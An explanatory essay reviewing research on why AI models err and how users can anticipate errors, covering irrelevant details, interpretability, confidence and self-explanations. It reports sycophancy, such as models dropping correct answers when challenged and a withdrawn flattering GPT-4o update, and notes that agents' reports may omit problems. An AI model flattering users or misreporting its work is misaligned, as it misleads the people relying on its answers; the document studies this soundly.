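Mitchell also discusses a school mathematics problem about kiwis. Oliver picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Small kiwis still count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A model that subtracts the five small ones gets 185. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details like this to a set of word problems, and every model they tested did substantially worse.

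One possible explanation is that school problems seldom include a number the solver doesn't need, so using every number is usually a good shortcut. If so, a user should expect more errors when a question contains an irrelevant number. The user can easily check for such a number, remove it and ask again.

The Apple experiments predate today's models, which can do far harder mathematics, so they aren't a reason to expect a current model to fail the kiwi problem. The problem is also well known now, so a correct answer may show only that a model has seen it before. New problems with different irrelevant details would be a better test.

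*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reviews evidence that irrelevant information, the order of facts and changes of wording can all affect a model's answers. But "the answer may depend on the wording" is a weak error category, because it doesn't help people predict which version of a question will get the wrong answer.

### Agreement with the user

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. After a model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further on people's ratings of its answers. Song and colleagues note that this training can amplify biases because the raters are biased. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree with its users.

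The trigger for sycophancy is usually something in the user's message, such as an opinion, a suggested answer or an objection. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five chatbots. When the user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. When the user challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of the questions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

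The 2023 figures are too old to show how often current models do this. But sycophancy is an unusually practical category, because users can see the trigger and avoid it. Someone asking about a photo of mugs can write "How many have no steam?" instead of "There are five without steam, aren't there?"

Sycophancy also makes a chatbot's agreement weaker evidence that a claim is true. Suppose a user thinks a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and the chatbot confirms 95% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Its agreement then raises the probability to about 90%. If sycophancy leads the chatbot to confirm 40% of false claims instead, its agreement raises the probability to only about 70%.

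### Predicting from design or from beliefs

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what something will do. In the *design stance*, one predicts from how a thing is built and what it is for. For example, people expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time without knowing what is inside it. In the *intentional stance*, one assumes the thing has beliefs and aims and will act sensibly on them. For example, a chess player can predict many of a computer's moves by assuming it wants to win.

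McCoy and colleagues come close to taking the design stance, since they start from what developers train a model to do. Users often take the intentional stance, as when they say that a chatbot is bluffing or wants to please them. Mitchell notes that chatbots' use of "I" encourages this.

Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper contains an example in which each stance works for one model and fails for another. They asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". From the intentional stance, a user might reason that the model knows how to spell the word and is trying to answer correctly, so it will answer "1". DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate attempts. The design stance does better here. Language models process text in chunks, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, so they may have trouble counting single letters.

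The same company's reasoning model, R1, wrote out the word letter by letter and counted one D. A user who knew only about the chunks would have expected another mistake, while one who imagined a careful person checking each letter would have predicted correctly. Someone who knew how R1's training differed from V3's could also have predicted this from its design, but few users know that much. The intentional stance is easy to use, even where it misleads, because it requires no technical knowledge.

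No study seems to have taught people causes like these and measured whether they then predicted a model's errors better. Stringham and colleagues taught people descriptions of where a model failed, not why. So it is unknown whether someone who learns "rare details that nobody could work out" would do better than someone who learns "birthdays of minor figures". The first description also covers case numbers and street addresses. But to apply it, the user has to judge whether a detail is rare and whether it follows a pattern, and could get either judgement wrong.

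### Is "hallucination" too broad?

The best-known word for AI errors, "hallucination", covers errors with many of these causes. Kalai and colleagues use it for plausible falsehoods in general, including the wrong birthdays and the miscounted Ds. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates answers that conflict with facts about the world from those that conflict with the instructions or documents a user supplied. It also points out that a wrong answer is not always a guess, since models can repeat common misconceptions.

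The word "hallucination" is little help in predicting errors if it means any plausible falsehood. The category then covers nearly all errors, but users can't tell whether an answer belongs to it until they know the answer is wrong. Knowing that a model hallucinates doesn't help them decide whether to be more careful with birthdays or with capital cities.

Some researchers prefer narrower terms. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses "confabulation" for answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that may change each time someone asks. Asking again may expose a confabulation, but not a common misconception that the model repeats every time. Yona and colleagues would apply "hallucination" only to errors that a model states without appropriate qualification. They call it an "honest mistake" when a model is wrong but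 has no internal sign of uncertainty.

A broad word can still prompt people to check an AI system's answers. The lawyers who cited six nonexistent cases could have caught the error without a theory of training data, if they had known that a chatbot can invent cases and had looked each one up. A general warning may be all a user needs when mistakes are serious enough to justify checking every answer, but it doesn't help the user choose which answers to check when only some are worth checking.

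## What does looking inside a model add?

Researchers can infer the causes of a model's errors from its training and the mistakes it makes, or look for them inside the model. A neural network turns a photo or a question into long lists of numbers, then recalculates them layer by layer until it produces an answer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how they lead to the answer.

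Looking inside a model might help users by revealing a category they can apply on their own, or by leading to a tool that reads the model's internal state and displays a warning.

### Human concepts inside a model

In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues introduced *concept activation vectors*, a way to test whether a network uses a concept that people already have. To test for stripes, researchers run the network on photos of striped things and on random photos, and find the direction in which the network's internal numbers for the striped photos differ from those for the random ones. They then check whether shifting a photo's numbers slightly in that direction makes the network more likely to answer "zebra". The same test could have shown that rulers influenced the skin-lesion network, but only if someone had thought to test for rulers.

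A *concept bottleneck model* is built to predict which concepts on a fixed list apply to an image, then base its answer on those predictions. MIT News' *Improving AI models' ability to explain their predictions* gives the example of a doctor who puts "clustered brown dots" and "variegated pigmentation" on the list for melanoma.

Such a model can help users who don't know the correct answer. A doctor may be unsure whether a mole is cancerous and still see that its colour is even. If the model reports "variegated pigmentation", the doctor knows that its answer rests on a mistake. But these models sometimes base their answers partly on information that isn't in the listed concepts, a problem known as *leakage*. They are also still less accurate than ordinary models, according to MIT News.

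*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses concept bottleneck models to find error categories. Among the images that a model got wrong, its program identifies the concepts that most affect the model's answers. It then groups images for which the model predicted similar values for those concepts, and describes each group by the concepts that set it apart. In one test, a model added two handwritten digits. The program found a group of images in which the model had read a 3 on the right as a 2, and so gave 5 as the sum of 3 and 3.

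In another group, the model read both digits correctly but still got the sum wrong. The researchers had coloured 90% of the pairs of 1s red, and the model failed on the uncoloured pairs, which it had rarely seen. Someone looking at the model's list of concepts could catch the misread 3 but not the failure on uncoloured 1s, where every concept on the list would be correct.

Konforti and colleagues tested the program on four image sets with known flaws. For each flaw, they took the group that matched it best and checked its ten most typical images. Between 78% and 100% of these images had the flaw, depending on the image set and how the researchers had trained the model. The earlier method Domino scored between 41% and 86% on the same models. However, the lists of concepts already included those needed to describe the flaws, such as the colour red, and a developer looking for an unknown flaw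 might not have the right concept on the list.

### Using concepts to flag a single answer

Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, used concepts to judge one image at a time. Their method, ORCA, works with CLIP, a model that scores how well a piece of text matches an image. For a set of photos showing ten kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, it has four steps:

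1. A language model suggests distinctive visual features of each kind of object, and the researchers keep the best ten for each, making 100 in all.
2. CLIP scores how well each of the 100 features matches the photo.
3. The program takes the ten features with the highest scores and counts how many belong to each kind of object.
4. The kind with the most features is the answer, and its share of the ten is the confidence. If the confidence is below a chosen threshold, the program flags the answer as a likely error.

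In one of the researchers' examples, a photo shows a ship near a road, and the usual method labels it "automobile" with high confidence. ORCA finds strong matches for the features "road vehicle" and "four wheels", which belong to automobiles, but also for "cargo area" and "trailer", which belong to trucks. If five of the top ten features belonged to automobiles, four to trucks and one to ships, the label would still be "automobile", but with only 50% confidence.

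A refined version gives more weight to the highest-ranked features. The table compares it with the usual method, which uses CLIP's confidence in a single label such as "ship". For each method, the threshold is set to flag only 5% of the correct answers.

| Images | Errors flagged, usual method | Errors flagged, ORCA | AUROC, usual method | AUROC, ORCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten kinds of object | 41% | 47% | 0.889 | 0.890 |
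| A thousand kinds of object | 27% | 28% | 0.794 | 0.809 |
| Satellite photos of land | 20% | 29% | 0.764 | 0.776 |

The improvement is small except on the satellite photos, and even there ORCA misses most of the errors. The model classified half of those photos correctly. Out of 1,000 photos, ORCA would flag about 144 of the 500 wrong answers and 25 of the 500 right ones. A flagged answer is wrong 85% of the time, so it is worth checking, but 43% of the unflagged answers are also wrong.

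The features may be more useful to a person than the score. A user who sees "four wheels" listed as a reason for the answer has something specific to check, and anyone can see that a ship doesn't have four wheels. Nguyen and colleagues measured how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones, but not whether people made better judgements when they saw the features.

### How a familiar name can lead to an invented answer

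Unlike ORCA, a *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need a list of concepts to start with. It is a second network that learns to express a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few *features* from a very large set. Researchers then examine which inputs activate each feature.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied this method to small models in Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 families. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong. Across all four subjects, one feature was active mainly for known names and another mainly for unknown names. For example, the first responded to the film *12 Angry Men* and the second to the non-existent *20 Angry Men*.

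The researchers then changed the strength of these features to see whether the features affected the model's answers. When they boosted the "unknown" feature in the smallest Gemma 2 model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Boosting the "known" feature led it to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, instead of declining.

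*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers traced the interactions between features like these in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. The model declines to answer by default, because any question from a user switches on features that lead to a reply such as "I cannot find a record of this person". A familiar name switches on "known answer" features, which suppress this default and allow the model to answer.

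| Question | Is the name familiar to the model? | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Yes | Basketball |
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | No | Declines |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | No | Declines |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Yes | Names a paper that Karpathy didn't write |

Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher. His name activated some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Michael Jordan's did. These features suppressed the model's default of declining to answer, even though it couldn't reliably name one of his papers. The model gave a plausible title, but it belonged to a famous paper in his field by other people. When the researchers weakened the "known answer" features enough, the model declined to answer.

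These results suggest that users could apply the error category *a familiar name with unfamiliar details*, which would cover questions about a minor paper by a famous scientist or the primary school of a famous footballer. A user relying on the category "obscure names" would have worried more about Batson than about Karpathy, but the model declined to answer about Batson and gave a wrong answer about Karpathy. A user who has seen a chatbot decline to answer about an obscure person may also conclude that it always declines when it lacks the information, and so trust its answer about a famous person.

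The evidence for this category is a plausible mechanism and a single naturally occurring example. Neither study measured whether models make more errors about the obscure details of famous people than about other things. Ferrando and colleagues also left out names for which a model got exactly one fact right, though these partly known names are close to what the category describes.

Researchers only partly understand the mechanism. Anthropic's researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get clear effects, and boosting the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. They also chose to present cases where their method had worked. Newer models may handle half-known names differently.

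Users can't do this kind of tracing themselves. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that it takes a few hours of human effort to understand what happens, even when the prompt is only tens of words long. But users can take the category from such research and apply it without access to the model.

A warning tool would need that access, but not a full trace. In another small Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature whose strength before the answer partly predicted whether the answer would be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to statements about unknown things, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation. The researchers excluded questions that the model declined to answer, so its internal state contained some information about errors it went on to make. Chen and colleagues' proof about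 the limits of explanations doesn't rule out this kind of trace, so a tool that displayed it could give users information that the answer doesn't contain.

### New words for a model's concepts

The difference between known and unknown names is easy to explain to users, because people also recognise some names and not others. A model may also use concepts that no existing word describes. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a program that surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move may have been based on a general concept that people still don't understand.

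Using an existing word for a concept found inside a model can mislead people. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new word would have reminded people that the network's concept probably differs from their own. Error categories could have the same problem. If a developer says that a model fails on "ambiguous questions", users will apply their own idea of ambiguity, which may not match the questions the model gets wrong.

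One objection is that a longer description in ordinary words would do just as well. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may always be possible, but think it would often be too cumbersome to use. They compare it to having no word for "house" and having to describe one every time.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn a new word and then explain it. They added made-up words to Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and trained only the numbers that represent each word. One word stood for wrong answers. When the researchers asked for an answer of that kind, the replies scored as high for wrongness as the deliberately wrong training examples.

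Gemma had never seen a definition of this new word, but when the researchers asked what it meant, Gemma described "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". They tested such explanations by putting them into requests in place of the new words. Across seven concepts, the new words moved Gemma's replies an average of 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to the target. Longer definitions, which another model compiled from Gemma's descriptions, moved them 83% of the way, and the first one-word synonym that Gemma offered moved them only 25%.

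Some synonyms worked even though they made no sense to people. Gemma's synonym for a word that meant "a one-sentence answer" was "lack". When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 43 sentences to 16. The same request cut the median reply of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

The word for wrong answers makes the model give them on request, but it doesn't help anyone predict which ordinary questions the model will get wrong, so it isn't an error category. The longer definition also mentions random strings of characters and refusals to engage, which are very different from replying "5" when four mugs have no steam.

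"Lack" illustrates a more general difficulty with new words. Imagine that researchers found a model often fails on "blick" questions, but people couldn't tell these from other questions. A program would have to label each question for them. The labels might be accurate, but the word would add nothing, because users would be relying on the program's warning.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that having a word for a concept isn't the same as understanding it. They recommend choosing concepts only a little beyond what people already know, so that people can learn them. They cite research on the chess program AlphaZero as evidence that this is possible. Researchers found concepts in the program that were new to human players and taught them to four grandmasters.

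All four grandmasters had won world titles, so the result doesn't show that ordinary users could learn a model's concepts. The concepts also described how to play well, not where AlphaZero makes mistakes. A concept that describes errors might be easier to learn, since a user only has to recognise the cases it covers, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Do explanations help people predict a model's answers?

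An explanation can be wrong about how a model works and still help people predict its answers. When Anthropic researchers looked at how Claude adds 36 and 59, they found one process that estimates the total and another that works out the last digit. But when someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes carrying the 1. A person who believed this would be wrong about the calculation but would correctly predict that Claude answers 95.

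*Simulation studies* measure how well people can predict a model's answers, with and without explanations. In the task described in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a person sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then tries to infer how the model will answer a different question. A good explanation should apply to many new questions and lead to correct predictions. According to *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), people in the 2023 study found models' explanations very convincing, but this did not correlate with how well the explanations helped them predict the models' answers.

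In 2020, Hase and Bansal used a two-phase version of the task, in which people predict a model's behaviour first without explanations and then with them. The difference between the two scores measures how much the explanations help. More recent studies have made the same comparison, often with language models replacing some or all of the people.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used it to test the explanations of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, a model read a short description of a patient, decided whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its decision. Five other language models then predicted what the first model would say about a similar patient, who differed in at most two respects, such as age and cholesterol. The study included 7,000 such pairs of cases, on subjects ranging from diabetes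 to moral dilemmas.

The researchers measured the benefit as a share of the largest improvement possible:

(*A*<sub>with</sub> − *A*<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>without</sub>)

Here *A*<sub>with</sub> and *A*<sub>without</sub> are the predictors' accuracy with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the explanation has removed 6 of every 20 mistakes, so the benefit is 30%.

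Explanations from all 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which removed between 11% and 37% of the predictors' mistakes. The average benefit was 6% for moral dilemmas and 43% for diabetes.

Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A reader who relied on the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight again.

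To find out whether models have special knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced some explanations with ones from a different model that had given the same answer. A GPT-5 model's own explanations removed 36% of the predictors' mistakes on average, compared with 32% for explanations from other models. The difference was similar or smaller for the other model families. Most of the benefit therefore came from a sensible explanation, and only a little from anything the model alone could know.

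Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested people as well as models. They used yes-or-no questions that required some reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. The human participants saw GPT-4's answer to one question, which the researchers attributed to a "robot", and predicted how the robot would answer a related question, even if they thought that answer was wrong. The study used 50 original questions, each with seven follow-ups.

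Explanations improved predictions by both people and language models. The weaker language model gained about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger one about 15. These gains may partly reflect a greater willingness to guess. Without explanations, the weaker model was right only 41% of the time on one set of questions, worse than tossing a coin, probably because it often decided it couldn't infer an answer, which the researchers counted as a failure.

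These studies provide fairly good evidence that explanations help predict a model's answers, but most of that evidence comes from tests in which language models, not people, made the predictions. They also provide little evidence about whether people can predict errors. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* points out that people may predict what a model will say from their own knowledge of the subject instead of from the explanation. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who always predicts the correct answer will be right about the model 90% of the time without foreseeing any of its errors.

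An explanation could therefore improve people's predictions overall without helping them on the cases the model gets wrong. A study of error prediction would have to report those cases separately. It would also have to account for what participants know about the subject, because people can predict a model's answer without being able to tell whether it's wrong.

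## Which signs in an answer show that it is wrong?

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise his paper about poetry workshops and environmental change. Claude replied that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper isn't about memory and doesn't mention that figure, but Illingworth knew this only because he had written it. He found the summary well written, and he thinks a precise figure makes a sentence feel as if someone has checked it.

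Readers who can't check an answer have to judge it by how it looks. A feature of an answer is a sign of error only if it is more common in wrong answers than in right ones, and many of the features people rely on are not more common in wrong answers.

### Fluency, length and tone

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading them. In the study, 122 people read a model's answers to exam or trivia questions, each with an explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The table compares these estimates with the probability that the model assigned to its answer, which chatbots don't normally display. The AUROC measures how well each separated right answers from wrong ones.

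| | Model's own probability | People reading the explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People did only slightly better than guessing (0.5). Steyvers calls the difference between the columns the "discrimination gap" (UC Irvine, 2025). The models are old, and specialists might do better, since most participants didn't know the subjects of the questions. But people who don't know the subject have the most need for signs that an answer is wrong.

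Longer explanations made people more confident in the models' answers but no better at judging which were correct. In a second experiment, the researchers had the models explain the same answers at different lengths. With GPT-3.5, for example, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one 34, while the briefest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People's AUROC was 0.54 for answers with long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest replies, which is not a meaningful difference.

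A friendly tone has a similar effect. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 477 people tried what they thought was a new AI health assistant. It gave everyone false information, such as the claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) likewise reports that a warmer chatbot led people to agree more often with its incorrect answers.

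Readers can check the reasoning in an explanation, but in one study explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI system whether or not its answer was right. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people a set of hard yes-or-no questions with answers from an AI system called Theta, half of them wrong. Adding an explanation raised the share of people who agreed with Theta from 67% to 78% when its answer was right, and from 78% to 83% when it was wrong. People agreed more with the wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

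### How wrong advice makes people more confident

A wrong answer can convince people without being long or friendly. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always say that they didn't know. Some also had access to advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that got almost all of these questions wrong. Its answers were brief, as the researchers had instructed.

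When no money was at stake, people without the AI said "I don't know" to between 17% and 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment. With the AI, they did so for 1% to 6%. The share of questions they answered correctly fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. In one experiment with 812 people, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 30 without the AI and 76 with it.

Some participants in that experiment earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". Those with the AI got 17% right and 81% wrong, so they lost an average of about 6 cents per question, while people without it lost about 1 cent. The average confidence of those with the AI was 74, which, read as a probability, implies a gain of about 5 cents per question. The money made people a little more careful, since they asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4.

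The results of Marcoccia and colleagues show that people can learn little from how a wrong answer looks when they can't check it against their own knowledge. The results don't show how much harm AI advice does in general, because the questions were chosen so that the AI would be wrong. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, got many of the same questions right.

### Stated confidence

A model's confidence can appear in its tone or, when a user asks, as a percentage. The percentage could be more useful than the tone, even if it is always too high. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of success on tasks where it succeeds 60% of the time, and a 70% chance on tasks where it succeeds 30% of the time. A user who took these figures at face value would rely on the model too much, but one who compared them would know which tasks were riskier.

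In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated how often it would succeed, but most gave higher estimates for the tasks they could do than for those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling the two apart, although Anthropic's Claude models seemed to be improving.

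Feedback helped only some models. In another experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could do half of them. Even after seeing its own failures, every model predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. But Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even.

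A model's confidence doesn't reliably become more accurate as it works on a task. Barkan and colleagues had ten models carry out longer software repairs and asked them after each step how confident they were of succeeding. Only four were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than after the first step, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. An AI agent's confidence at the end of a long job is therefore not enough reason to trust the result, especially as its report may leave out problems it met. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old, so current models may do better.

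Developers could word an answer to reflect the probability the model assigns to it. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by selecting cases where the wording, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", happened to match that probability. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in these cases, but their own final answers were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who rejected the model's answer chose the right one 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

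An earlier paper, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), found a similar result with numerical confidence scores. In the study, 72 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from an AI model. Some participants saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, and the researchers had checked that these figures were accurate. The figures helped people trust the model more when it was more likely to be right, but this wasn't enough to improve their decisions.

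When there are only two possible answers, a low confidence score is a weak sign of error. The model gives the answer to which it assigns the higher probability, so if its probabilities are accurate, it is right at least half the time even when its confidence is lowest. Overriding a model that is right six times out of ten improves accuracy only if the person is right more often than that on the same cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this requires knowledge the model lacks. Their participants may have had little of it, since the statistics they used as a guide came from the same census data the model was trained on.

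### Contradictions within an answer

If two statements in an answer can't both be true, at least one of them is wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half.

Three of ChatGPT's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and none of its 12 for right answers did. The researchers had asked it to explain why a given answer was correct, even when it wasn't, so contradictions may be more or less common in ordinary use.

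A contradiction in an answer is a stronger sign of error when fewer right answers contain one. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and 25 of the wrong ones contain a contradiction. If 2% of the 900 right answers also contain one, perhaps because of a slip in a minor detail, then 43 answers contain a contradiction and 25 of those (58%) are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers. But if 20% of the right answers contain one, which is still compatible with finding none in 12, only 12% of the answers with a contradiction are wrong.

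The absence of a contradiction is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. In the example with 2%, about 8% of answers without a contradiction are still wrong.

People notice contradictions, but not reliably. Among those who saw a wrong answer with a consistent explanation, 83% agreed with the answer. When the explanation contradicted itself, 70% still agreed. These explanations were under 180 words and needed no special knowledge to follow, so people would probably miss more contradictions in a long technical answer.

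### Asking again

A user can also ask the same question several times and check whether the answers contradict each other. This works best when the model is guessing, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same person's birthday.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot five times how many of the mugs in a photo have no steam, and the right answer is 4. The chance that all five answers match depends on how the model tends to answer:

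| How the model answers | Chance that five answers match |
| --- | --- |
| Always "4" | 100% |
| "4" and "5" equally often | 6% |
| "5" nine times out of ten, otherwise "4" | 59% |
| Always "5" | 100% |

If the model is equally likely to answer 4 or 5, five attempts will nearly always show both answers, whereas two attempts will show only one of them half the time. But when the model answers "5" nine times out of ten, a user who takes the most common answer as correct will usually be wrong.

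Suppose a user has 100 questions. The model always answers 80 of them correctly, splits evenly between the right answer and one wrong answer on 10, and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 10. If the user asks each question once, about 15 of the answers will be wrong. If they ask each question five times and keep only the answers that all match, about 91 answers will remain, and about 10 of those will be wrong. The error rate falls only from 15% to 11%, because repetition filters out nearly all the guesses but none of the stable mistakes. Althoubi's results suggest that stable mistakes may make up a larger share of errors when a model's reasoning is switched on.

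Matching answers can therefore make people too confident. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then try the same questions again using follow-up prompts. People changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19 and less confident in 8. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

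When a user asks the same question again in a new conversation, the model can't see its earlier answer, so it can't copy it. Asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation is a different test, because a sycophantic model may abandon a correct answer.

Asking a different system could expose some mistakes that the first one makes consistently, if the second doesn't make them too. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, but those people may also have been more careful.

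### Signs that need no knowledge of the subject

Users can spot some errors without knowing the subject. Someone who knows nothing about South America can still check an answer about it that depends on dividing 213 by 430, or notice that a chatbot has given two different birthdays for the same person. But if the answers are consistent, the user needs something to compare them with, such as a source, to tell whether they are wrong.

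Links to sources helped people in the Kim study tell right answers from wrong ones. When Theta gave no explanation, adding links reduced agreement with its wrong answers from 78% to 68% and raised agreement with its right answers from 67% to 73%. The links in the study were all real and relevant, and tended to be accurate, but users can't assume this of every link an AI system gives them.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened one every time they could. Yazan and colleagues also found that some people always check facts and others never do. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them.

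Some participants treated a missing link as a warning, and 29 of them said they had rejected answers for this reason. In this experiment, a missing link was unrelated to whether the answer was correct, because the researchers had decided at random which answers would have links.

Reminding people that an answer may be wrong doesn't seem to be enough to lower their trust. In the Penn State experiment, some participants saw a small warning icon and others had a button that checked the chatbot's claims. The icon alone made no difference, and trust fell only among people who clicked the button. When clicking was optional, nearly half clicked, though those who did may have been more sceptical to begin with.

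Asking the model to argue both sides is not a good substitute for checking other sources. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, 2024) found that people relied less on wrong explanations when they saw contrasting ones, but did not do significantly better than people using a search engine.

Illingworth asks for the original source every time, which he says takes about two minutes. Someone who knew nothing about poetry workshops could have searched his paper for "27%", found nothing, and seen that the paper came out in 2018, not 2019 as Claude had said. This check can expose an invented finding, but a user would have to read the paper to discover that a summary has left out something important.

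## How are error categories found and checked?

Looking up a source can expose one wrong answer. To tell users which kinds of question to look up in future, someone has to collect many errors and work out what they have in common. Researchers have taken these errors from test data, from people who examine a system, and from records of real conversations. The resulting description of where the system fails is a guess, and many such guesses turn out to be false.

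### Searching test data

A developer with thousands of test cases and their correct answers knows which cases the system got wrong, but may not see what those cases have in common. *Domino* describes models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, and some models learned to detect the drain instead of the collapse. These models often made mistakes on patients without a drain, including patients with untreated collapsed lungs. "No chest drain" would be a good error category, but the data may not record which X-rays show a drain, so the developer can't simply sort the errors that way.

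*Slice discovery* programs search for such groups automatically. Domino does this in three steps:

1. It turns each image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that similar images get similar numbers. The model that does this also handles text, so a photo of a snowy road ends up close to the words "snowy road".
2. It sorts the images into groups, taking into account both what they look like and what the system got wrong.
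3. It averages the embeddings in each group and subtracts the average for the group's most common type of image. From a list of thousands of phrases, it then picks the one closest to what is left.

The second step differs from ordinary clustering, which would use only the images. For an image with embedding *z*, correct answer *y* and system's answer *ŷ*, Domino scores how well the image fits group *j* as

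*P*(*j*) × *P*(*z* | *j*) × *P*(*y* | *j*)<sup>γ</sup> × *P*(*ŷ* | *j*)<sup>γ</sup>

If γ is zero, the groups depend only on how the images look. A larger γ favours groups in which the system makes the same mistake, such as missing a collapsed lung, even if the images look less alike.

The developers tested Domino on 1,235 problems they had built with known answers. In each problem, a model did badly on a group of cases because the group was rare in the training data, because of a misleading link like the one with chest drains, or because many of the group's training labels were wrong. Domino found the group in 36% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. With ordinary photos, its first choice of phrase was the group's name or a synonym 35% to 41% of the time, depending on the type of problem. The developers warn that such a tool can give people a false sense of security,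 since a model may be failing on groups the tool has missed.

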